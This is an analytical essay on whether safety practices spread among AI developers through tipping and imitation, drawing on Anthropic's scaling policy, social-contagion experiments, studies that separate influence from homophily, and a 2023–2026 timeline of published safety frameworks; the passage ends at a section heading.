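A single threshold can't describe this policy. Anthropic will try to copy an affordable safeguard if even one competitor has it, but it commits to delaying a model to match its competitors only if all of them are careful. The policy's first commitment reverses an ordinary threshold, because it applies when no competitor has a comparable model and lapses when one catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's slower equilibrium, the leading firm is also the one that waits.

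Suppose that five competitors are close to a highly capable model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all five are careful, it has to delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If it has such evidence for only four, neither commitment to delay applies, although Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Secrecy makes the condition even harder to meet. If Anthropic had an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each careful competitor, it would have a 59% chance of getting it for all five.

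### The dispute over version 3

The earlier policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped this commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its policy because of what it expected other developers to do, rather than waiting for them to act first as developers do in a threshold model.

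Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and that uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. US politics had also turned against regulation, and it seemed impossible for one company alone to achieve the strongest protection against model theft. Anthropic still thinks the original policy encouraged others to adopt similar ones, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months.

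The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep its commitments, but that it broke promises people had relied on. Some employees had described the policy as binding, and the company benefited from that impression. Mowshowitz also points out that the old policy's exception applied when another developer went first and Anthropic's models would add little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic could reach a dangerous capability first, without the safeguards it recommends.

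Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues in reply that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. His argument has some merit. Williams and Freund describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They think the company had three options: pausing, invoking its exception by arguing that its models added little risk, or dropping the commitment openly. They prefer the third, partly because the new policy requires regular public reports on risk.

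That defence seems convincing on honesty, but it doesn't settle how other developers will respond. The critics and the more sympathetic reviewers largely agree about that. Mowshowitz expects the change to make others less willing to bear costs for safety. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports.

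### Could safeguards unravel?

Threshold models can describe abandonment as well as adoption. In the first example with six developers, suppose all six have the safeguard. If one abandons it permanently, the other five still get a benefit of 3 each and keep the safeguard. If two abandon it, the remaining four get only 2.5 each, and they all drop it.

Clauses like OpenAI's could make such a collapse both easier to start and more limited. If every developer had one, a single careless release could allow them all to loosen their safeguards at once rather than one after another, which would look like the effect of a common cause. Each would still have to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer, so protections could weaken a lot but would not disappear. Anthropic has set a different limit by committing to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever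 its competitors do. The safeguards at risk are mainly the stronger ones that companies have yet to build.

This fear is exaggerated if safety is a substitute in practice, meaning that when one developer weakens its safeguards, its rivals have more reason to keep theirs, perhaps to win over cautious customers. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests the opposite, but the developers' own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI has argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and has called for shared safety checks, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But it had also paused training of its own most capable models to work on safety and security, which it described as a competitive disadvantage.

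## Laboratory and online experiments on tipping

In an experiment, researchers can put several groups of people in the same situation and change one thing between them. If they assign the versions at random, a common cause can't explain why one group adopts something and another doesn't.

### Reinforcement from several contacts

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Centola built twelve networks in six matched pairs. In one network of each pair, many of a person's buddies were also each other's buddies, while in the other, the same number of ties were placed at random. After three weeks, the forum had reached an average of 54% of people in the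 clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it had spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

People were significantly more likely to register after a second buddy had done so than after only one. A third buddy's registration raised the chance again, but by less, and further registrations made no measurable difference, perhaps because few people had that many buddies who registered. People who joined after more invitations were also more committed. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

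This is a mild form of complex contagion. In Centola and Macy's simulations, random ties could almost stop a behaviour from spreading, but in the experiment they only hindered the forum's spread, so one contact must have been enough for some people. A second email also serves as a reminder, and the experiment can't fully separate that effect from social reinforcement. Joining a forum takes little effort, and Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for difficult behaviours, such as dieting, but did not test any.

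### Popularity that everyone can see

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the closest experiment to global feedback, which took place on a music website. The site's 14,341 visitors, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

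In every world, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no counts. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were popular. The best songs, as judged by visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. (Part of that increase may have come from people clicking on whatever was at the top.)

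*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, used false counts that inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Salganik and Watts (2009) got results similar to those of the original experiment with a very different pool of participants.

Global feedback is therefore real and can make the same starting conditions lead to different outcomes. The experiments do not show whether it produces a jump, because they compared three levels of influence and did not vary a song's appeal in small steps.

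Anyone who saw only one world would probably have concluded that the winning song was the best. Salganik and colleagues point out that people who can see each other's choices appear to agree, which makes success look predictable in retrospect. A technical standard that every AI developer has adopted could look inevitable for the same reason.

### A committed minority

An experiment on naming comes much closer to showing a jump. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, had 194 people play in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both players typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, and didn't know how large the group was or how popular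 each name was.

Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with 25% or more, most of the other players switched to it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

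The 25% depends on how much people remember. The players behaved roughly as if each used whichever name had been more common among their last 12 partners. Let *C* be the committed share of the group and *x* the share of the whole group using the new name. Then

*x* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is the chance that most of 12 random partners used the new name, with a tie counting as half. If *C* is 20%, a few people happen to meet so many confederates that they switch, but the new name stays at about 21%. Once *C* passes 24.2%, this low solution disappears and the new name takes over. The calculation isn't in the paper, but Centola and colleagues get almost the same figure, 24.3%, from their own simulations of large groups.

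The same calculation gives very different answers under other assumptions.

| What people remember | What matching pays | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 partners | Same for both names | 11% |
| Last 12 partners | Same for both names | 24% |
| Last 100 partners | Same for both names | 39% |
| Last 12 partners | Twice as much for the new name | 10% |
| Last 12 partners | Twice as much for the old name | 43% |

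If players could see what the whole group was doing, none of them would switch until half of the group had. A minority of only a quarter of the group was enough because the other players saw so little of what the group was doing. Some players happened to meet an unusual number of confederates, switched first, and then helped persuade the rest. AI developers can follow nearly all of their rivals' public decisions, so a small minority of developers can't count on chance to win its first converts.

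Centola and colleagues themselves warn that 25% is not a universal value, but 20–30% has become a standard summary of the research, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) repeats it. The broadest support seems to come from *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, a review by Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues that puts the typical tipping point at around 25% across models, experiments and historical data. But the range is 10% to 43%, and only 36% of the empirical cases tipped at or below 25%.

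The review's threshold is the share of adopters, committed or not, at the moment when adoption accelerates most. On a logistic curve, the textbook S-curve, that moment always comes at 21% of final adoption. On the Bass curve with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4, it comes at about 17%, although Bass's model has no tipping point. Many values near 25% are therefore weak evidence that a committed quarter of a population can change everyone else's behaviour.

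### When groups stay with a norm they dislike

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups that had a reason to change, unlike those in the naming experiment, where neither name was worth more than the other. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of 20 people, and paired the members of each group at random in each round to choose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue. Then, one by one, the players' payments changed so that green was worth *b* more to them than blue. Everyone knew how fast this was likely to happen.

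The difficulty was that partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the other colour. Suppose that it rises in proportion, up to *p*, and that a share *q* of the group has switched to green. Someone who chooses green then meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and pays *p*(1 − *q*), for an average loss of *p*(1 − *q*)². Choosing blue costs *pq*² on average. Green is better once *b* exceeds the difference, *p*(1 − 2*q*), which means that *q* has to be above

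1/2 − *b*/(2*p*).

The paper's tipping threshold is the share of the group that has to switch before choosing green pays for a person who doesn't expect to influence anyone else. It is 43% if *b* is 14% of *p*, and 30% if *b* is 40% of *p*. To reach it, some people have to switch first and lose money in the hope that others will follow.

Andreoni and colleagues ran six groups under each of nine conditions.

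| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who switch earliest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
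| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

A threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. Andreoni and colleagues estimated two of its parameters from their own data, which makes this result less impressive, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half the conditions and used it to predict the others.

In the baseline condition, all six groups stayed with blue even after everyone had come to prefer green. Letting players set the penalty themselves made things worse, because they tended to raise it after losing money to a mismatch. Those who tried to start a change were more tolerant of risk and less keen to conform than the other players. Even in groups that did switch, most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

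A poll showing players what others wanted also greatly helped groups switch, while faster feedback on others' choices reduced attempts to start a change. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that fast feedback discouraged potential leaders by showing them that most people were still choosing blue. Some of these comparisons are shaky because each condition had only six groups. If smaller groups made no difference, a result as lopsided as three switches to none would still occur about 9% of the time. For the poll, where the result was five to none, the figure is less than 1%.

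Group identity, as well as money, can keep people with an old choice. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues recruited about 800 Americans around the 2020 presidential election and formed groups of 12 supporters of the same party. Players earned money by making the same choice as their partners. Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers offered a random half of its members more money for choosing the other one.

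When the options were the symbols @ and #, the change spread from the half with the new offer to most of the others, reaching 69% of the largest possible spillover. Other groups chose between pictures of a victorious Trump and a victorious Biden. Republicans settled on Trump and Democrats on Biden, and on average the intervention had no effect beyond the people it targeted. These groups remained split and their members lost money as a result, although the pictures themselves had no effect on payments. Offering an incentive to half of the group, twice the supposed critical share, was not enough to end the split, partly because some people turned down the extra money. Developers might similarly resist a safeguard that they strongly associated with one rival's public image.

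### From volunteers to rival firms

A few randomised trials have used real firms. Chaurey, Nayyar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms*, gave energy-saving sewing-machine motors to some of 505 leather-goods firms in Dhaka. Firms within 500 metres of a recipient became 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to adopt the motor, according to IPA's *Social Learning and Technology Adoption*, a summary by the non-profit that helped run the trial. The effect was stronger between firms with similar products, so firms that were probably competitors did copy each other. But Lin (2026), in *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms*, a discussion of the trial, notes that the motor cuts electricity use by 71%, costs $46 and takes 20 minutes to install.

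Competition had a clearer effect in Ghana, where Hardy and McCasland (2021), in *It takes two*, trained randomly chosen garment makers in a new weaving technique. Hardly any untrained firms learned it until the researchers created demand by offering contracts for the work. Trained owners who received contracts taught about five times as many peers as those who did not. However, owners still waiting for a contract seemed less willing to teach, apparently because a peer might get the work instead (Hardy and McCasland, 2018, *It Takes Two*).

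Both trials concern techniques that make money for adopters, so they support the idea that capabilities spread between competing AI developers, at least when the firms that have them gain from sharing them or can't hide them. Neither trial gave firms a costly safeguard that their rivals could decline to adopt.

The 25% tipping threshold from the naming experiment doesn't apply to AI developers. The experiment's players were anonymous equals choosing between two names of the same value. Three of twelve AI developers, or 25%, had restricted their strongest models by the end of September 2026, but these companies are unequal rivals and face costs and laws. The confederates in the experiment also never gave in, because they had nothing to lose. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a model are a much weaker commitment than theirs.

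The unpredictability of the music market probably carries over to AI developers, since it requires only that people respond to each other's choices, and chance plays a larger part with twelve developers than with thousands of listeners. The lesson about the disadvantage of moving first should also hold if the safeguard is a strategic complement. If customers leave a cautious developer for a careless one, a rule that binds both removes much of that disadvantage, much as a smaller penalty allowed five of Andreoni and colleagues' six groups to change.

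The poll's success is harder to transfer to AI developers. The students had little reason to lie about which colour they preferred, but a developer benefits when its rivals hold back, so it can gain by announcing support for a safeguard it doesn't intend to adopt.

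## Adoption records from outside AI and the problem of telling influence from common causes

Experiments can show that people influence one another, but a jump in a group of 20 volunteers is little evidence of whether markets and industries jump too. Records of real adoption cover far more people over much longer periods. But nobody assigned anything at random, so most patterns in these records have several possible explanations.

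### Looking for jumps

Michard and Bouchaud tested their prediction about the speed of change on three sets of data: falling birth rates in a dozen European countries, the spread of mobile phones in five of them, and the fading of applause at a Paris concert studio. They predicted that the exponent relating the height of the peak in speed to its width would be −2/3 near the critical strength of imitation and −1 without imitation. The estimate for applause was −0.64. The estimates for births and phones were −0.62 and −0.71, but which value belongs to which differs between the paper's abstract and its text.

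The values for births, phones and applause are all close to −2/3, which suggests imitation, but births and phones changed smoothly. Only applause ever stopped abruptly, in two recordings where it ended in less than a second, about as long as the room's echo. A concert hall is close to ideal for global feedback because everyone can hear the total applause. But a performer walking off the stage might also silence everyone at once.

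The birth and phone results could also have arisen without imitation. An exponent of −2/3 means that a peak half as wide contains about 21% less of the total change. That could happen if the fast phase involved a smaller part of the population in the countries where it was shortest.

Facebook offers a record of global feedback on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2007, its users could see which applications (small programs such as poker games) their friends had installed, and a list of all applications ranked by total users. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Influence in Online Systems* (Onnela and Reed-Tsochas, 2009) tracked about 104 million installations of 2,705 applications, nearly all that existed. The hourly fluctuations in an application's installations should grow as the average raised to a power, which is 0.5 if users decide independently and 1 if they all act together. This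 exponent was about 0.55 for applications with fewer than 55 new installations a day and 0.85 for more popular ones, as if social influence began at that level.

Onnela and Reed-Tsochas conclude that this break is not a popularity threshold, and that it is not like crossing an epidemic threshold. They built artificial applications that always kept the same rank, by taking each hour's growth from whichever real application held that rank at the time. The break disappeared, and even the unpopular artificial applications had an exponent of about 0.84. They couldn't tell whether the change between the two regimes was sharp or gradual.

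It may not even be a sign of influence. *How Do Online Social Networks Grow?* (2014) finds that people acting alone can produce seemingly collective patterns if their activity varies enough. A daily rhythm could do something similar. Suppose people install applications independently, but at a rate that typically varies by two-thirds of its average as they wake and sleep. Chance then dominates the fluctuations of small applications, while the shared rhythm dominates those of large ones. A rough calculation puts the break at about 55 installations a day, with exponents of 0.56 below it and 0.94 above. (This doesn't by itself explain why the break vanished in the artificial data.)

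Gleeson, Cellai and colleagues (2013), in *A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour*, used the same records to test whether users followed an application's total or recent popularity. In one simulation, users chose applications in proportion to their total installations. In another, they copied recent installations, mostly from the previous few days. Both produced a roughly realistic spread of final popularity, but only the second reproduced how applications grew over time. This is a problem for Xue and colleagues' model, in which feedback depends on the total number of adopters to date. However, Gleeson and colleagues had no data on friendships, so they let simulated users see recent installations across all of Facebook. Their model therefore can't separate the influence of friends from that of Facebook users as a whole.

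Xue and colleagues name Twitter as an example of rapid spread under population-wide influence. *Modeling the adoption of innovations in the presence of geographic and media influences* (Toole, Cha and González, 2011) traced its growth through 408 US cities from 2006 to 2009. Twitter spread from San Francisco to college towns, then to large cities, then to suburbs and rural areas. A word-of-mouth model fitted the national total until about week 120, when news coverage took off. After that, the model predicted far too few users. It matched the actual numbers only if mass media increased the number of users two- to fourfold.

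The media coverage was a response to Twitter's popularity, so it was probably a form of global feedback. But the study measures the effect of the coverage as whatever the word-of-mouth model failed to explain, which would include anything else that made Twitter more attractive at the time. The study also doesn't show a tipping point. Toole and colleagues say that a city reached critical mass when 13.5% of its eventual users had signed up, but every city passes that mark, including one where adoption grows at a constant rate.

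### The antibiotic that everyone was advertising

The best-known evidence that professionals copy one another comes from a study of how doctors adopted tetracycline, an antibiotic that worked against many kinds of bacteria. The company Lederle launched it in November 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel used prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners in four small Illinois cities first prescribed it. Interviewers also asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and whom they discussed their work with. The resulting book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a classic because it seemed to show the drug spreading from colleague to colleague. Later researchers assumed that contagion had occurred and used the data to study how it worked.

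Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, questioned that assumption. Tetracycline was the newest member of a familiar family of drugs, had fewer side effects than its rivals and cost no more. Doctors could see within days whether it had worked, and they had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion. Lederle also made sure they had heard of the drug, which it sold as Achromycin. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman recalled. Lederle's budget allowed for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, in addition to journal advertisements and sales visits.

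To test whether marketing could explain the pattern, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three medical journals. They assumed that the effect of an advertisement faded by 25% a month, the rate that best fitted the data. They then estimated each doctor's chance of adopting in each of 17 months. They measured exposure to earlier adopters in four ways, two based on direct ties and two based on doctors with similar positions in the network, who might compete for status.

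When the model left out advertising, contagion was statistically significant by all four measures. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure as for a doctor with none. Contagion was no longer significant by any of the measures once advertising was added, while Lederle's advertising had a strong effect in most versions. A model with advertising and no contagion fitted about as well as one with both.

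This is a strong case against the original finding, but it doesn't show that colleagues had no influence. By one of the four measures, the greatest exposure still multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.7, though the sample of 121 doctors was too small to distinguish this from no effect. In the doctors' own accounts, salespeople were the first source of information for 52% and colleagues for only 10%, but colleagues were the last source before adoption for 28% and salespeople for 5%. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model doesn't separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it, and so could miss a modest influence on that decision.

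The re-analysis counts against local influence, because doctors with more adopting contacts were not significantly more likely to adopt within a given month. But it cannot readily distinguish global feedback from advertising. The advertising figures and the overall share of doctors who have adopted vary by month but not by doctor, and they rise together. If each doctor had responded to tetracycline's popularity in the profession as a whole, the result would look much like the effect of Lederle's advertising. Only the background evidence, such as the 105 mailings, makes advertising the more likely explanation.

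Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied another product and still found contagion among doctors after controlling for marketing and many other factors. Heavy users influenced others to a different degree from light users, which simple counts of adopters would miss.

### Why the data can mislead

Suppose firms come in pairs whose members know each other well, but no firm influences another. Half of the firms are cautious and have a 50% chance of adopting a safeguard in any year. The other half are bold and have a 10% chance. Firms pair up only with others of their own type.

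Among firms still without the safeguard after a year, 39% of those whose partner has adopted it will adopt it in the second year, compared with 19% of the rest. This difference arises because partners are the same type of firm, so a firm whose partner has adopted is more likely to be cautious itself. The partner's decision has no influence on it. The tendency of similar actors to form ties is called homophily. Someone who knew each firm's type could compare cautious firms with other cautious firms and would find a 50% chance of adoption whether or not the partner had adopted, but often nobody has recorded the trait that matters.

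Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both who is tied to whom and who adopts, no amount of data on ties and adoption can separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. They list six reasons why two friends might both jump off a bridge, including a shared love of danger and the fact that the bridge is falling down. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording either every trait that affects adoption or every trait that affects the ties.

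They also show that a popular test for influence can fail. When Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, the test counts it as evidence of influence if Joey's behavior predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. But people whom others name as friends may differ systematically from the people who name them, and in a simulation without any influence, this difference was enough to produce the same asymmetry.

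Imitation can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. When similar people imitate one another, a trait with no effect on their choices can still predict those choices. Granovetter's suggestion to look for characteristics that predict thresholds is vulnerable to this mistake. If safety-minded developers happened to cluster in one city and copied their neighbours, location would predict adoption just as well as a real commitment to safety.

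Growing public pressure can produce the same adoption figures as influence between firms, even if all the firms are identical. Suppose the pressure gives each firm that hasn't yet adopted a 10% chance of adopting in the first year, 20% in the second and 38% in the third. The share of adopters rises from zero to 10%, then 28%, then about 55%. If there is instead no growing pressure, and each remaining firm's chance of adopting in a given year is 10% plus the share that have already adopted, the figures are the same. Better statistics can't distinguish these explanations, though a record of when the pressure began might.

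A third difficulty arises even when everyone responds to the same group average. Suppose each firm in an industry runs two safety tests regardless of what the others do, plus half the industry's average number of tests. The average must then be four, because 2 + 4/2 = 4. An industry in which every firm runs four tests without copying the others would look the same. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because a person and their mirror image also move together, and an observer who didn't understand mirrors couldn't tell which was following the other. Shalizi and Thomas summarise his result as showing that the strength of a group's influence is generally impossible to recover without strong assumptions, and sometimes even with them.

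The two industries would respond differently to an outside change. If a new law led each firm to run one more test regardless of what other firms did, the average would rise to six in the first industry and to five in the second. Researchers can therefore detect imitation if an outside change affects firms' behaviour and they know its direct effect.

### How large the error can be

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured how much similarity between friends can look like influence. They used data on 27.4 million people on Yahoo's instant messaging service, some of whom adopted Yahoo! Go, a mobile service, in the five months after its launch in July 2007. In one early period, people with at least one friend who had adopted were nine times as likely to adopt as people chosen at random.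 Aral and colleagues then used 46 characteristics, such as age, location and the kinds of web pages people read, to match each person who had an adopting friend with someone who had been equally likely to have one but didn't. With this matched comparison, the ratio fell from nine to about three.

Overall, the usual methods overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. Among people with at least one adopting friend, influence could account for 49.8% of adoptions, and similarity accounted for the rest. The 49.8% is an upper bound, because people may have been alike in ways that the 46 characteristics missed. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, inferred people's tastes from their past adoptions, and found that accounting for these tastes reduced the apparent role of influence significantly more than matching on other observable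 characteristics did.

Timing is also weak evidence of influence. Friends were up to six times as likely to adopt Yahoo! Go within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were random. But friends who adopted at the same time were also especially similar, and ignoring this overstated the effect of influence on same-day adoption by about 200%. Two AI developers may likewise announce the same safeguard in the same week because they are similar, even if neither influenced the other.

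Similarity between friends can even look like complex contagion. In the comparison with random people, each additional adopting friend seemed to matter more than the one before, and this kind of reinforcement can produce a jump in adoption. After matching, each additional friend mattered about as much as the last or less. The apparent reinforcement arose because people with several adopting friends belonged to especially close-knit groups of similar people.

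A better method is to find something that changes one person's behaviour but can affect a friend only through that person. Aral and Nicolaides (2017) used the weather in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, with five years of data on about 1.1 million runners, many of whom had friends in other places. If rain in one city keeps a runner at home and a friend somewhere dry also runs less, neither shared tastes nor the friend's own weather can easily explain it. They found that exercise was contagious, and that less active runners influenced more active ones but not the reverse. Complex contagion did not explain the pattern.

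### Reinforcement that leaves no trace

*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) shows that people can reinforce each other's adoption without making it accelerate in an unusual way, so the shape of an adoption curve may not reveal the reinforcement. In an experiment on a mobile phone network with 48 million users, randomly selected people received encouragement to use a voucher for mobile data. Within a week, having one contact who had used a voucher raised a person's chance of using one by about 1 percentage point, and having two raised it by about 6 points. Two independent chances of 1% would have added up to only 2 points, so the contacts reinforced each other strongly.

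Lee and colleagues then simulated a contagion in which each person has 20 contacts and each early adopter persuades an average of 1.2 others. With mild reinforcement, adoption grew exponentially at first, as it would have without any. Growth became faster than exponential only when reinforcement was much stronger. While adopters are rare, hardly anyone has two adopting contacts, so reinforcement has little effect. Early exponential growth is therefore weak evidence against complex contagion.

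This reassurance may not cover the reinforcement they measured. On their scale, independent contacts have a value of 1. The simulated curve visibly accelerated at 2, and the experiment's estimate was about 3. The simulated and real networks differ, so they are hard to compare directly, but the result is most reliable for mild reinforcement.

Another approach looks at the people around each adopter rather than the overall curve. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2025) tries to classify each adoption as spontaneous, caused by simple contagion, or caused by complex contagion, in populations where all three can occur. In simulated data, information about an adopter and their contacts is generally enough to tell the mechanisms apart, though accuracy varies with the strength of contagion. The method considers only these three explanations, so if similar people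 adopt together without influencing one another, it could misclassify their adoptions as contagion.

### When companies copy companies

Most of these records concern individuals. Davis and Greve's *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997) is a closer comparison for AI developers because it tracks two defences that large US companies adopted during a wave of hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets shareholders other than an unwelcome buyer purchase new shares cheaply if that buyer builds a large stake, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a generous payment if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Poison pills spread quickly and did so between companies that shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly between companies based near each other.

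The takeover wave was an obvious common cause. It explains why companies wanted defences, but not why one defence spread between companies that shared directors and the other between companies located near each other. Comparing two practices in the same companies also helps separate influence from similarity between companies, because a company's general nervousness about takeovers should have affected both practices.

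The speed at which the poison pill spread is weaker evidence of influence. In November 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld its use, which gave the many large US companies legally based in Delaware a reason to adopt it at about the same time. Companies that shared directors may also have shared lawyers and bankers who recommended it. The route by which a practice spreads can therefore be better evidence of influence than its speed.

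A similar comparison for AI developers might use one safety practice that requires technical know-how and another that mainly requires senior management's approval. If the pattern of adoption matched researchers' moves between developers for the first practice, and ties through shared investors or industry bodies for the second, it would be hard to explain both patterns by a single outside cause.

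### What could identify influence among a dozen firms

Matching on 46 characteristics won't work with twelve developers, because there are more characteristics than firms and no two firms are alike enough. Better evidence would come from an event that pushed one developer to adopt a practice and had no direct effect on the others, as rain did for runners. A court order against one company or a new chief executive with unusual views might work. A serious security breach would be less useful, because every rival would also take it as a warning about its own security.

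Researchers would then need to know when each of the other firms found out and when it decided, which announcement dates don't reveal. Internal documents, or interviews soon afterwards, could show whether managers discussed the rival's move before deciding or only cited it later.

Shalizi and Thomas mention another test, which measures the effect of similarity alone by looking at someone who resembles a person as much as the suspected influencer does but could not have influenced them. Among developers, a practice that a rival kept secret could serve the same purpose. If developers adopt a rival's secret practices as reliably as its public ones, they are probably responding to the same circumstances, but influence is much more likely if they adopt the secret practices only after a leak.

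One event would rarely be enough to detect influence. Suppose a developer adopts a safeguard because of a court order, and each of the other eleven has a 10% chance of adopting it in the next six months without influence and a 30% chance with it. Four or more adoptions would be convincing evidence of influence, since there is a less than 2% chance of that many without it. But even with influence, the chance of four or more is only 43%, so researchers would miss a tripling of the adoption rate more often than not. With three such events involving different practices, the total number of subsequent adoptions would reveal the influence about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

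These figures are valid only if developers decide independently apart from the first one's influence, so a new law or a public scandal in the same six months could ruin the test. Researchers must also choose the events before knowing what followed. If they started from the safeguards that had spread and then looked for a court order or a new chief executive behind each one, they would find influence far too often.

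## How published safety frameworks and safeguards spread, 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks have the clearest record of any safety practice among AI developers, since each one has a publication date. In September 2023 one developer had a framework. By March 2025 twelve did, and seven of those frameworks had appeared since the start of that year. A deadline set by governments is a simpler explanation for most of this increase than a threshold model, although the increase looks a lot like the jump that such models predict.

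| Date | Event | Developers with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | 3 |
| Rest of 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul; four more companies sign; Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) publish | 11 |
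| By March 2025 | Nvidia | 12 |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | 12 |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | 12 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | |

In Seoul, companies without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, the week before the summit.

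The list then stopped growing, and METR counted the same twelve developers in December 2025 as in March. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine leading AI companies, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai) as of June 2026.

### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow Anthropic?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and it credits the policy with the similar frameworks that followed. OpenAI's came about three months later and Google DeepMind's about eight. If they were imitating Anthropic, we would expect a lag of several months, since a company has to notice the policy, decide to adopt one too, and write it.

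However, the idea came from METR, which introduced it in 2023 before any developer had such a policy. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR's proposal and "industry best practices", which may or may not include Anthropic's policy. If OpenAI and Anthropic both got the idea from METR, they were like the Illinois doctors who had all heard about tetracycline from the same drug company. The UK also held its first AI safety summit in November 2023, between the two companies' publications, which may have given OpenAI another reason to have a policy ready.

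Magic is probably a better example of imitation. It published its framework in 2024, months before it signed the Seoul commitments, so no pledge or law required it to. But Magic could also have been responding to METR or its investors, and it is only one start-up.

### The deadline

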